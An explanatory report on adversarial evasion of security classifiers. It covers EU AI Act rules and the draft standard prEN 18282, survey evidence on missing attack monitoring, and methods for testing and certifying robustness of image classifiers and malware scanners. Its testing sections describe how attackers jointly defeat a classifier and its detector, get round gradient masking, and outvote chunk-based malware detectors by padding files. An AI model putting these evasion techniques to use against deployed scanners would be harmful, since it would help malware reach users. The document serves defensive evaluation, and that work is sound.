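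Article 9 of the AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. This stops a provider from deciding what counts as a pass after seeing the results. The Act does not set the thresholds or link them specifically to evasion.

A threshold also means little unless the attack is specified. If a provider required a detector to catch at least half of all attacks, the detector with random switching would have passed after Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack and failed after their second, although only the attack had changed.

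prEN 18282 could give more guidance. In its scope, CEN and CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a technical or organisational solution achieves its goal, and clause 11.9 deals with acceptance criteria. The clause shares page 39 with the start of the next chapter, however, and appears to cover every type of test in the standard. It is unlikely to contain detailed numerical thresholds for malware scanners, face recognition and other systems. It may instead tell providers how to choose their own.

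The draft's introduction also allows a provider to use an alternative if a particular technique is not reasonably attainable, with a justification in the technical documentation. That is sensible, given how often published detectors have failed, but it means an assessor will have to judge the provider's reasons as well as its test results.

### The progress of the draft standard

A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested to support an EU law. Following one is voluntary, but it gives a company a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews a published standard against the Act. The presumption applies only once a reference to the standard appears in the EU's Official Journal.

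The standards for high-risk systems are late. *Σε πλήρη εφαρμογή η Πράξη της ΕΕ για την ΤΝ*, a report in the Cypriot newspaper Politis on a European Parliament research note, gives the original deadline as April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) made an exception for their AI standards. If the outcome of a draft's enquiry, in which national members and others can comment, is positive, the two bodies can publish the draft without a formal vote. They then address the comments in the next version. If they do this for prEN 18282, any weakness that reviewers found in the clauses on detection or acceptance criteria could remain in the first edition.

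The draft entered its enquiry in May 2026. In Lithuania the consultation ran from 15 May to 14 July, according to the national listing for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In July, Luxembourg's standards office still classed the draft as under development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). A catalogue entry from that summer for CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027.

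The first harmonised standard for the EU AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. The law firm Arthur Cox reports in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026), dated 2 December, that the Official Journal now refers to the standard. It gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, but not with the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15. Politis reports that the other standards requested for high-risk systems were still in development after EN 18286 appeared.

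Outsiders have also had trouble following how these standards are developed. In November, the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The public can see that prEN 18282 will have a clause on detecting evasion, but has to buy the draft to read what the clause requires.

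### When the AI Act applies, and to which classifiers

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems partly because the standards were delayed. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in law enforcement or migration, and the later one to AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment, such as some machinery and medical devices. If prEN 18282 comes out as planned in January 2027, providers in the first group will have less than eleven months to apply it, and the Commission will still have to review it.

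Many security classifiers will not be subject to Article 15(5) even then. Annex III of the Act, which lists the high-risk uses, includes remote biometric identification but excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. A camera system that searches a crowd for a suspect is therefore high-risk, while the face check at a bank's login generally is not. The annex also includes systems that assess creditworthiness, with an exception for those that detect financial fraud.

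The annex does not list malware scanners or phishing filters by name. It includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but under the Act's introductory text, components used solely for cybersecurity do not count. A company that supplies a malware scanner to a power station would therefore not normally have to meet Article 15(5) for that scanner.

The most explicit requirement to detect evasion therefore does not cover most of the classifiers that attackers have the clearest reason to evade. The makers of these classifiers can still use the new standard, since CEN and CENELEC state that it can also apply to systems that are not high-risk. A customer could require compliance with it in a contract.

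## Why attack-specific monitoring is often missing

Attack-specific monitoring is designed to reveal attacks on the classifier. Many frameworks don't require it, and many operators don't do it. The evidence about operators is better, because researchers have interviewed and surveyed them several times since 2020. Researchers mostly have to infer why frameworks don't require it.

### Lists written for every kind of AI

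The High-Level Expert Group wrote ALTAI for AI systems of all kinds, so its questions may have had to stay general. People who have used the list support this explanation. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied it to SMIRK, a prototype that brakes a car when its camera and radar detect a pedestrian. They answered the questions as a fictional company that would sell SMIRK to a carmaker. They found the robustness questions relevant but very broad, and recommended separate versions of the list for different industries and for the design, development and operation of a system. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) cite two reviews of official documents that also found them too general.

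But generality can't fully explain the omission, because the same list includes a question about monitoring for bias throughout a system's life. A question about how an organisation would notice an attack on its model would be no more specialised, and would apply to a spam filter as well as a car.

Another possible reason is that there is no agreed way to measure attack detection, although ALTAI's treatment of fairness weakens this explanation. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 63 publications and found significant barriers to standard criteria. Measures of fairness were the most developed, which fits ALTAI's greater detail on bias. But fairness has no single agreed definition either, and Borg and colleagues complain that ALTAI requires organisations to define it without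 offering any options. The expert group could have left organisations to choose how to measure attack detection too.

### Leaving attacks to a security certificate

Borg and colleagues drop ALTAI's detailed questions about attacks, calling them "somewhat redundant" because an earlier question already covers security certification. Company X would have SMIRK certified under ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, and they argue that the certification would include penetration testing.

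A certificate can miss evasion attacks, such as projecting a picture of a pedestrian onto the road to make the car brake. Their own plan includes audits by machine-learning experts, but the only attacks it names are data poisoning and model inversion. ALTAI names evasion in one of its detailed questions, so a company that skipped those questions could lose its only reminder to consider it.

SMIRK does have a component that might catch some evasion attempts. Its "safety cage", which is similar to the tests for unusual inputs described earlier, rejects images that look unlike the training data and prompts the driver to take over. The designers added it mainly to prevent unnecessary braking and do not consider an attacker who tries to get past it.

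This was one exercise with an imaginary company, so it shows how competent engineers might reason but not how often they do. Interviews have given similar results. In *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2021 study of 15 practitioners, 13 named conventional defences such as passwords or encryption, and the other two mentioned no defence. Eight of the 13 also mentioned a defence against attacks on machine learning, but they had often built it into their data pipeline without thinking of it as security.

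### What practitioners have told researchers

In the first large set of interviews, now six years old, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues spoke to developers and security staff at 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity (*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, 2020). Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of the attacks, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

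When the researchers asked which attack would hurt most, ten organisations chose poisoning and two chose adversarial examples. One security analyst called attacks on models "futuristic" compared with phishing and ordinary malware. Many analysts also assumed that popular machine-learning toolkits were already secure against such attacks. Some things have changed since then. For example, MITRE now maintains ATLAS, a shared catalogue of attacks of the kind Kumar and colleagues called for.

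Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and asked whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but few of them described an attack on machine learning.

| What the respondent described | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other attack not aimed at machine learning | 4 |
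| Too vague to classify | 9 |

Two of the three evasion cases were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In the third, job seekers gamed a recruitment system.

The survey may undercount attacks because practitioners don't always recognise them. In answer to a different question, one respondent wrote that users had posted trial comments to learn what set off spam and abuse filters, then shared what they found. This is direct testimony that people probe live classifiers, but the respondent gave it as an example of membership inference, a privacy attack.

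Among practitioners who considered evasion irrelevant, eleven said an attacker couldn't reach the inputs, ten said it didn't apply to their use, and seven said nobody would have a motive. These can be good reasons for a hospital that runs a model on its own records, but they don't apply to a malware scanner, because the attacker writes the file being scanned. The 15 respondents from IT security companies rated evasion as more relevant than the others did, so lack of concern is a weaker explanation for missing monitoring at those companies.

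Monitoring may stay rare because few incidents are known. Survey respondents who had experienced or expected a circumvention reported more protective measures, such as incident response plans. If organisations invest only after they notice an attack, those without monitoring may never notice one and so never invest. The survey can't confirm this, because organisations with more protection may just be better at noticing attacks.

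Lack of training may be another reason. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites an earlier study in which almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks on machine learning. In the 2026 study by Kakkad and colleagues, concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. That study had only 12 participants, some recruited at a cybersecurity conference in 2023. One of its two results for a background in machine learning (p = 0.056) narrowly missed the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the difference between the two backgrounds could easily be due to chance.

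### Monitoring as quality control

The 2025 survey of 91 practitioners by Naveed and colleagues is better evidence of current practice. It found that 77% monitor their systems in production, mainly for model performance, response time, use of computing resources and drift. Security and privacy violations made up 11% of the problems respondents described. The researchers give data poisoning, data leakage and model theft as examples, but not evasion.

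Some respondents look for attacks on their models with firewalls, security scanners and security information and event management (SIEM) systems, which collect security records from across an organisation. These tools can reveal an account that sends too many queries. They cannot detect that a file contains code chosen to lower its malware score unless they also receive the classifier's data.

Respondents do not seem indifferent to attacks, despite the low priority attacks receive. Security received 8% of their choices for what they most wanted to monitor, not far behind model performance at 12% and response time at 11%. But the options for improving monitoring tools included performance, fairness and privacy, and none for attacks, so anyone who wanted better attack detection had to write it in. The researchers may have shared the common view that monitoring is a check on quality.

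Monitoring of any kind also adds work and cost, which was the most common theme (40%) among respondents who described difficulties with it. An attack detector would add more of both, along with more of the false alarms that respondents already complained about.

### Who can see the attack

The provider that builds a classifier knows how it works, but often the organisation that deploys it has access to the traffic. Ten of the 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed bought machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the supplier to provide "robust algorithms and platforms". A customer who expects this may not look for attacks.

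In the SMIRK exercise, Borg and colleagues similarly expect the carmaker to lead most of the security work, because SMIRK depends on the car's network. The first two of SMIRK's four planned versions have no outside connection, so Company X would receive no data from the road. The third would upload data every night, so engineers could investigate odd events afterwards.

The division disappears when one company both builds and runs the classifier, as Facebook does with its spam filters and Anthropic does with its screening classifiers. Both companies designed these systems with persistent attackers in mind, which supports the explanation, although the companies also have more money and staff than most.

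Even within one company, teams may each hold only part of the evidence. In the earlier example of 30 related files, a security analyst might see that four accounts had submitted them, while a machine-learning engineer saw only that some scores had fallen from 0.91 to 0.46. Neither would have much reason to suspect an attack. Kumar and colleagues describe machine-learning systems as "illegible" to security analysts, who get no information about how they operate. But none of these studies counted how many companies keep the two sets of logs apart, so the effect of separate logs is still an inference.

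### Classifiers outside the high-risk rules

The AI Act's requirement to detect attacks applies only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that the list of uses in Annex III is exhaustive. A phishing filter therefore does not become high-risk under the annex just because its failure could do serious harm.

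The exclusion for cybersecurity components in critical infrastructure comes from recital 55 of the Act. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page applies this to electricity grids. AI that monitors a grid's communication networks for intrusions or malware is not high-risk, but AI that looks for anomalies in the grid's operating data to support shutdown decisions is. The classification depends on whether a system protects people or equipment directly, even though an attacker who evaded the network monitor might go on to disrupt the grid.

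The law firm William Fry points out that the exception for fraud detection applies to creditworthiness assessments but not to the pricing of life and health insurance. An insurer's pricing system stays high-risk even if it can also help detect fraud, unless the fraud detector is really a separate system.

Some security classifiers could still be high-risk if they are part of products that need an independent safety assessment. Under the draft guidelines, AI used for cybersecurity may fall into this category (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2026). Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that the Commission has taken this view of wireless devices. A classifier that protects such a device might therefore have to meet the requirement, while a scanner sold as ordinary software probably would not. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*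 explains that the guidelines are not binding even in their final form, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

The EU AI Act's exclusions cannot have caused the gap in monitoring. ALTAI and the interviews by Kumar and colleagues date from 2020, before the Act existed, and its high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The exclusions may help the gap persist, since they remove one reason for a reluctant company to close it. A security vendor still has a commercial reason to close it, because customers pay it to catch malware.

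### Should a framework require a detector?

A serious argument for leaving detectors out of a framework is that most published detectors have failed against attackers who knew about them, and attackers will study any detector that everyone must install. A company could also buy a weak detector, pass its assessment and stop worrying about attacks.

Suppose an operator thinks there is a 50% chance that someone is running a campaign against its classifier. It has a detector that, according to the vendor, catches 90% of campaigns within a month. If a month passes without an alarm, and false alarms are negligible, the operator should lower its estimate to

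$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5} \approx 9\%.$$

But if the detector catches only 5% of campaigns by attackers who have adapted to it, the right estimate is about 49%. The quiet month provided almost no evidence, but the operator now feels much safer and may cut back on sandbox tests or manual checks. A detector with many false alarms also does harm, because it takes analysts away from better evidence.

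This is a good argument against making everyone install a particular kind of detector, but a weaker one against requiring some preparation for attacks. Leaving the subject out can also lead operators whose accuracy and drift figures look normal to conclude that nobody is attacking the classifier, even though an attack would barely change those figures.

A framework could instead require an organisation to keep useful logs, practise responding to attacks and justify its choice of defences, none of which depends on a reliable detector. Kumar and colleagues made similar proposals in 2020, recommending that developers run the attacks they consider most harmful against their own system, check that they can trace the resulting events in the logs, and make those events available to the security team's SIEM system. They also called for written plans for responding to attacks on models.

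Requiring operators to justify a lack of attack-specific monitoring allows for differences between their systems. A vendor whose scanner runs offline could explain that it receives no query data and relies on samples from customers instead. The operator of a cloud service that already stores every query would find it harder to justify never comparing them.

An organisation could also meet these requirements without getting better at detecting attacks. It can store logs that nobody reads, or rehearse only attacks it knows it can catch. A successful drill with a familiar attack is therefore weak evidence that the team would notice a new one. A failed drill is more informative, because a security team that misses an attack launched by its own colleagues has little reason to expect to notice one from an outsider.

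## Testing and certifying a classifier's robustness

Testers can support a claim that a classifier resists evasion by attacking it and reporting how often they fail, or by proving that no attack can succeed within a stated budget, meaning a limit on changes to the input. A failed attack shows only that these testers did not find an adversarial input, and others may succeed. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) note in *RS-Del* that stronger attacks defeated six of nine defences accepted for a 2018 machine-learning conference months before it began. A proof rules out every attack within the budget, including those nobody has invented yet, but it doesn't cover larger changes.

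Attack tests and proofs together put upper and lower limits on a classifier's robustness. Suppose testers attack 1,000 malicious files that a scanner normally blocks, and get 150 of them through. The scanner can then withstand all attacks within the budget on at most 850 of the files. If a proof covers 800, the scanner withstands them on at least 800. The remaining 50 are undetermined, because a better attack might get them through or a better proof might cover them.

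### Robust accuracy

Let $B(x)$ be the set of all versions of an input $x$ that the attacker's budget permits, and let $F$ be the decision of the whole system. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the system is right about every permitted version:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{x' \in B(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[F(x') = y_i].$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[F(x') = y_i]$ is 1 if the system gives the correct class $y_i$ and 0 if it doesn't, so one misclassified version is enough to make the input count as a failure. Testers can't try everything in $B(x)$, so they use the worst version they can find, which makes their figure an upper bound. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the system classifies correctly and for which a proof holds, is a lower bound.

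Testers should combine their attacks input by input, because a classifier is robust on an input only if every attack on it fails. If two attacks each fool an otherwise perfect classifier on 30% of inputs, with no overlap, its robust accuracy against the two together is 40%, rather than the 70% measured with either one alone.

For a malware scanner, it makes sense to report results on malicious and harmless files separately, since attackers rarely want a harmless file blocked. The robust true-positive rate is the share of malicious files that the system stops in every permitted version. Testers should report it with the false-positive rate at the same thresholds.

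### How to run a test

Testers should start by writing down what the attacker knows and may change. They usually begin by assuming the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier and the detector, and can add a weaker attacker if that case matters. The limit on these changes might be a distance in pixels, a number of inserted bytes or a list of permitted changes to a program.

The test should then attack the classifier and the detector together. Suppose a scanner blocks files whose score $h(x')$ exceeds $t$, and a detector flags those whose score $g(x')$ exceeds $\tau$. An attacker who knows about both can search for a file that minimises

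$$L(x') = \max\big(h(x') - t,\; g(x') - \tau\big).$$

If $L(x')$ is zero or below, the file gets past both the scanner and the detector. Testing the two separately can greatly understate how many files do so. For example, an attack on the scanner alone might get 300 of 1,000 malicious files past it, but if the detector flags 180 of those, only 120 get past both. An attack that minimises $L$ might get only 250 files past the scanner, but all 250 would also get past the detector.

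Some defences stop a standard attack from working without making the classifier more robust, so testers have to adapt the attack. A common example is rounding pixel values, as in feature squeezing. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack doesn't change the input. Testers can leave out the rounding when they calculate the gradient and keep it when they check whether the attack succeeded. If the defence uses randomness, they can average the gradient over many runs. They should also try at least one attack that uses no gradients.

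A few checks can show that an attack is faulty. Its success rate should never fall as the perturbation budget grows, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does. For images, the rate should approach 100% when the budget is unlimited, because the attacker could then replace a 3 with an 8. Malware has no such obvious endpoint, since the program still has to work. An attacker with full knowledge of the classifier should do at least as well as one without it, and running an attack for more steps should not lower its success rate.

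Even careful evaluations sometimes show a slightly higher detection rate when the attacker is allowed more changes. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, attacked an unprotected malware classifier by inserting bytes after the file header. The classifier detected 76.0% of the altered malware when they inserted 2,048 bytes and 76.8% when they inserted 4,096. An attacker allowed 4,096 bytes could use fewer, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. The difference is only four files out of 500, but it shows that the search had not found the best attack at 4,096 bytes.

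Testers have to check that each altered program still does its job, for instance by running it in a sandbox. They should also report the number of inputs and the time or queries spent on each. If an attack fails on all 200 files in a test, it could still succeed on up to 1.5% of similar files, at 95% confidence.

### Standard attack suites

Designing a separate attack for every defence takes skill, and the results are hard to compare. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks on image classifiers. Two follow the gradient and adjust their own step sizes. Another searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The last uses random trials instead of gradients, so it can expose a defence that only hides its gradients. Users don't have to tune anything, which removes a common cause of weak tests. When Croce and Hein ran the suite on about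 50 published defences, robust accuracy was lower than reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to rank image classifiers. In its best-known test, the attacker may change each colour value in a small CIFAR-10 photograph by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 74% on this test, three points above the previous best. After a decade of research on this kind of attack, a leading classifier still failed on about a quarter of the photographs.

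A good result from an attack suite such as AutoAttack is necessary but not sufficient to show that a classifier is robust. RobustBench ranks only classifiers whose output is deterministic and whose gradients an attacker can use, because AutoAttack may be unreliable on others. Many detectors do not meet these conditions. AutoAttack also tries to change only the classifier's answer, so it does not test a separate detector unless the tester builds the detector into the target.

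A robustness test that changes pixels doesn't apply directly to malware. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) instead uses eight attacks on Windows malware from secml-malware, a public software package. These attacks add or alter parts of a program that don't affect what it does. Each attack had 60 seconds per file, which makes the test practical to repeat but doesn't show what an attacker with more time could do.

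### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is a way of turning an ordinary classifier, the base classifier, into one with a mathematical guarantee. The new, smoothed classifier gives the answer that the base classifier gives most often when someone adds random noise to the input. For an image, the procedure is:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to every pixel value in each copy.
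2. Run the base classifier on all the copies and count the answers.
3. From the counts, calculate a lower bound $p_A$ on the true probability of the leading class and an upper bound $p_B$ on that of the runner-up. These allow for chance in the sample.
4. If $p_A$ is greater than $p_B$, return the leading class together with the radius

$$R = \frac{s}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

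Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$. The smoothed classifier is guaranteed to give the same class for every image whose straight-line distance from the original is less than $R$.

With $s = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the two normal values are about 1.28 and −1.28, so

$$R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64.$$

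The guarantee works because a small shift of the image barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies, so the votes can't change much either. The worst possible base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If 90% of the original's copies are on the correct side, that boundary is 1.28 standard deviations away, which is a distance of 0.64 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Moving the image 0.3 towards the boundary leaves 75% of the copies on the correct side, and moving it 0.64 leaves half. No other base classifier with the same votes on the original can lose them faster, so the defender doesn't need to know how the base classifier works internally.

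More noise does not always increase the radius, since noisier copies are harder to classify. If doubling $s$ to 1.0 reduced $p_A$ to 0.7 and raised $p_B$ to 0.3, the radius would fall to about 0.52.

The certified radius also depends on the number of copies. If all 1,000 copies get the same answer, the defender can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.993. With two classes and $s = 0.5$, this gives a radius of 1.23. A unanimous result from 100,000 copies would raise it only to 1.91. Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because the votes are a sample. At 99.9% confidence, a service that certified 10 million inputs could issue up to about 10,000 invalid certificates.

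On a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 would cover a change of 0.64 to a single value, or a change of about 3 steps out of 255 to all 3,072 values. Results on larger photographs are weaker relative to image size. Huang and colleagues, writing in 2023, cite 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of about 0.5 as the best result at the time. Spread evenly over a photograph, a change of that size is less than one step per value.

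### Bounds on a network's output

Formal verification calculates what a particular network can output, without random sampling. Bound propagation, the basic method, starts with a range for each input value and works out the range of every later value in turn. If the lowest possible malware score is still above the threshold, no permitted change can let the file evade detection.

However, the ranges are often too wide. For example, a network might have two inputs, $x_1$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3. One unit calculates $x_1 - x_2$, which is between 0.1 and 0.5, and another calculates $x_1 + x_2$, which is between 0.5 and 0.9. Adding the two ranges puts the final score between 0.6 and 1.4. But the sum is $2x_1$, which can't be below 0.8. If the threshold is 0.7, the score always stays above it, but the simple method can't prove this because it doesn't account for both units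 depending on the same inputs.

Better verifiers track such relations. When a unit could be either active or inactive, they also split the problem into two cases and bound each one separately. This gives tighter bounds, but the number of cases can double with every uncertain unit. A verifier may therefore reach its time limit before it finds a proof or a counterexample.

Developers compare these tools in the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, where every tool gets the same networks, claims to check and time limits. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with splitting, won every year from 2021 to 2024. A winning tool settles more of the competition's problems than its rivals, but it may still be unable to analyze a large commercial classifier, and even if it can, the classifier may not be robust.

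### Why image certificates do not fit files

A certificate is useful only if the changes it covers resemble those an attacker can make. Distances designed for images suit files poorly because they compare inputs position by position and treat numerically close values as similar. If an attacker inserts one byte at the start of a program, every later byte shifts by one place, so nearly the whole file appears to have changed. Huang and colleagues add that byte values aren't quantities in the way that brightness is, and that a formula that permits adding −0.09 to a byte describes files that can't exist.

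A developer could certify robustness to changes in a file's features instead of its bytes. If no feature values within the certified radius mislead the classifier, no file with those values can either. But the radius is then measured in feature units, which don't reflect how hard a change is for an attacker to make. Adding one text string to a program can raise a count by 1, which exceeds a radius of 0.23 unless the developer has rescaled the features.

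That radius comes from an example in *Towards Certified Malware Detection* by Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026). They apply smoothing to 2,381 features of Windows programs, arranged in groups of about 50. They make 50 copies of a program's features, and in each copy they set a fifth of the groups to zero and add Gaussian noise to a tenth of the remaining features. They then take a vote across the copies and calculate the radius with the two-class form of the smoothing formula, $R = s\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

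But the claimed guarantee does not follow, because the proof behind this formula requires noise on every feature in every copy. With these settings, a given feature reaches the base classifier unaltered in about 72% of copies. The base classifier is a set of decision trees, which divide inputs at exact cut-off values. If a tree's decision depends on one feature that is just above a cut-off, an arbitrarily small change to that feature can flip the votes from all of those copies, even though the formula still gives a positive radius.

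The experiments by Giri and colleagues don't fill the gap, because none of them tested changes chosen on purpose, as an attacker's would be. They rewrote malware with a tool that changes a program's code but not its behaviour. Their ordinary classifier still detected 99.80% of it and the smoothed one 99.86%, so the rewriting had hardly any effect on either. A clear difference appeared only when they also disturbed 10% of the feature groups at random, which cut detection by the ordinary classifier to 94.77% and left the smoothed one at 99.86%.

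### Guarantees for a number of edits

Edit distance suits files better. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one file into another, so inserting a byte anywhere counts as one edit. Huang and colleagues developed a form of smoothing for edit distance that deletes bytes instead of adding noise. They delete each byte independently with probability $p$, run the base classifier on the remaining bytes, and repeat.

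Suppose an attacker overwrites $r$ bytes. With probability $p^r$, the random deletion removes all of them, and the classifier then sees nothing that the attacker changed. So if a share $\mu$ of the copies of the original file vote "malicious", the share for the altered file is at least

$$\mu - 1 + p^r.$$

A similar argument covers inserted and deleted bytes. If a simple majority decides, the largest number of edits the guarantee can cover is

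$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \mu)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down.

With a deletion probability of $p = 0.995$, each copy of a file keeps about one byte in 200. If an attacker alters 128 bytes, a copy has a 53% chance of containing none of them. If the base classifier labels 99% of the original file's copies "malicious", it must therefore give at least 52% of the altered file's copies the same label, so the majority verdict does not change. The verdict is guaranteed for up to 101 edits if 90% of the original's copies are labelled "malicious", and for up to 138 if all of them are.

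A classifier can work with so little of each file partly because many copies together cover nearly all of it. Huang and colleagues also suggest that some signs of malware appear in several places, and that others, such as the relative frequency of different bytes, survive deletion.

They tested this with MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. On about 42,000 training and 14,000 test files, smoothing at this deletion rate reduced ordinary accuracy from 98.9% to 96.5%. Certified accuracy was 91% at a radius of 128 edits, which covers more than $10^{606}$ possible files around one 10-kilobyte program. Deleting 99.9% of the bytes raised the median certified radius from 137 edits to 688 but lowered accuracy to 83.7%.

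The method did worse on files from VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files and scans them with many antivirus products. At a deletion rate of 99%, accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 98.9% without smoothing, and the median radius was 68 edits. A scanner may therefore do worse on live traffic than the method did on the first collection.

Attackers usually want malicious files to pass, so defenders can accept weaker protection against edits that make harmless files look malicious. If 5% of the votes are enough to label a file malicious, an attacker has to suppress nearly all the "malicious" votes. Huang and colleagues compensated for this low threshold by making the base classifier stricter, which kept false positives at 0.5%. The median radius rose from 137 to 578 edits for malicious files and fell to 10 for harmless ones, while the share of missed malware hardly changed. This trade-off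 suits a malware scanner, though a 0.5% false-positive rate is still high for a service that scans many files.

A guarantee covering a few hundred edits would stop some attacks that alter only a file's header. Edits on that scale could also affect traditional scanners, which look for fixed patterns. When the researchers ran one set of pattern-matching rules on the VirusTotal files, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. But other published attacks on classifiers change tens of thousands or millions of bytes. Against those, the only evidence for the smoothed classifier comes from tests, in which four of six attacks succeeded less often against it than against plain MalConv.

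The guarantee also takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 copies of each file to reach a verdict and 4,000 more to certify it at 95% confidence. At a deletion rate of 95%, processing the first test collection took 65 hours on one graphics processor, or about 17 seconds per file, compared with five minutes in total for the ordinary classifier. Certifying 10 million files a day at that speed would occupy roughly 1,900 processors. The software was not optimised, and a service might certify only a sample of files, but every verdict would still require 1,000 copies.

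### Guarantees for patched and inserted blocks

Malware authors often add one large block of bytes instead of scattering small edits. Gibert and colleagues designed a guarantee for this case. They divide a program into chunks of, for example, 512 bytes and train a classifier to label each chunk on its own. At run time, the classifier labels every chunk once, and the program gets the majority label, with ties counting as malicious. This procedure is deterministic, so the guarantee has no sampling error.

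A block of $p$ overwritten bytes can touch at most

$$\Delta = \left\lceil \frac{p}{z} \right\rceil + 1$$

chunks of size $z$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Each touched chunk may switch from a malicious vote to a benign one, which reduces the lead by two. The verdict is therefore safe if malicious votes lead by at least $2\Delta$.

The classifier needs a smaller lead, $\Delta$, to withstand inserted bytes, because they add benign votes without removing malicious ones. This works only if the original bytes stay in the same chunks, so the system pads the header and each section of the program with zeros until each fills a whole number of chunks.

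For example, a program of 51,200 bytes makes 100 chunks. If 80 vote "malicious" and 20 vote "benign", the lead is 60, so $\Delta$ can be up to 30 for overwriting and 60 for insertion. The verdict is then safe against one overwritten block of up to 14,848 bytes or one inserted block of up to 30,208 bytes. These limits far exceed 128 edits, but only because the attacker's changes must all fall in one block. An attacker who could overwrite one well-chosen byte in each of 31 chunks might flip 31 votes and have the file classified as benign.

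The table shows the share of test files that MalConv, using 512-byte chunks, classified correctly with a guarantee. Without an attack, this version was 96.1% accurate, compared with 97.0% for ordinary MalConv.

| Size of the block, relative to the file | Certified accuracy, overwritten | Certified accuracy, inserted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
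| 30% | 80.5% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 90% | – | 43.1% |
| 100% | – | 0% |

The last row shows a serious weakness. An attacker who can double a program's size can outvote all its original chunks, and adding harmless code is easy. The guarantee is least useful for small malicious programs, which are the easiest to double in size. A scanner could treat a large amount of unused content as suspicious, but some legitimate installers also contain a lot of data that never runs.

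Gibert and colleagues also attacked the system, using 500 malicious files and a search that mutated the inserted bytes and kept the best versions. The strongest test combined several ways of inserting content. Ordinary MalConv detected 33.0% of the altered files, compared with 85.2% for the chunk-based version, which had a certified accuracy of 81.6%. If the certificate covers everything the attack did, the true worst case for that budget is between 81.6% and 85.2%. That condition needs checking because adding a section to a Windows program also requires changes to its header, and a strict count would treat the affected header chunks as overwritten.

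The same test included a version of the random-deletion method, which detected 66.0% of the files. Gibert and colleagues ran it with a deletion rate of 3%, whereas Huang and colleagues had used rates from 90% to 99.9%, so the comparison probably understates how well random deletion can do.

Chunk voting takes much less computation than random deletion because it goes through each file once instead of thousands of times. Training also takes less computation, since the network processes only one chunk of each program at a time. However, the classifier never sees the whole file at once, so it can't check, for example, whether the header is consistent with the code. All the tests used programs of one megabyte or less.

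### Guarantees with no limit on size

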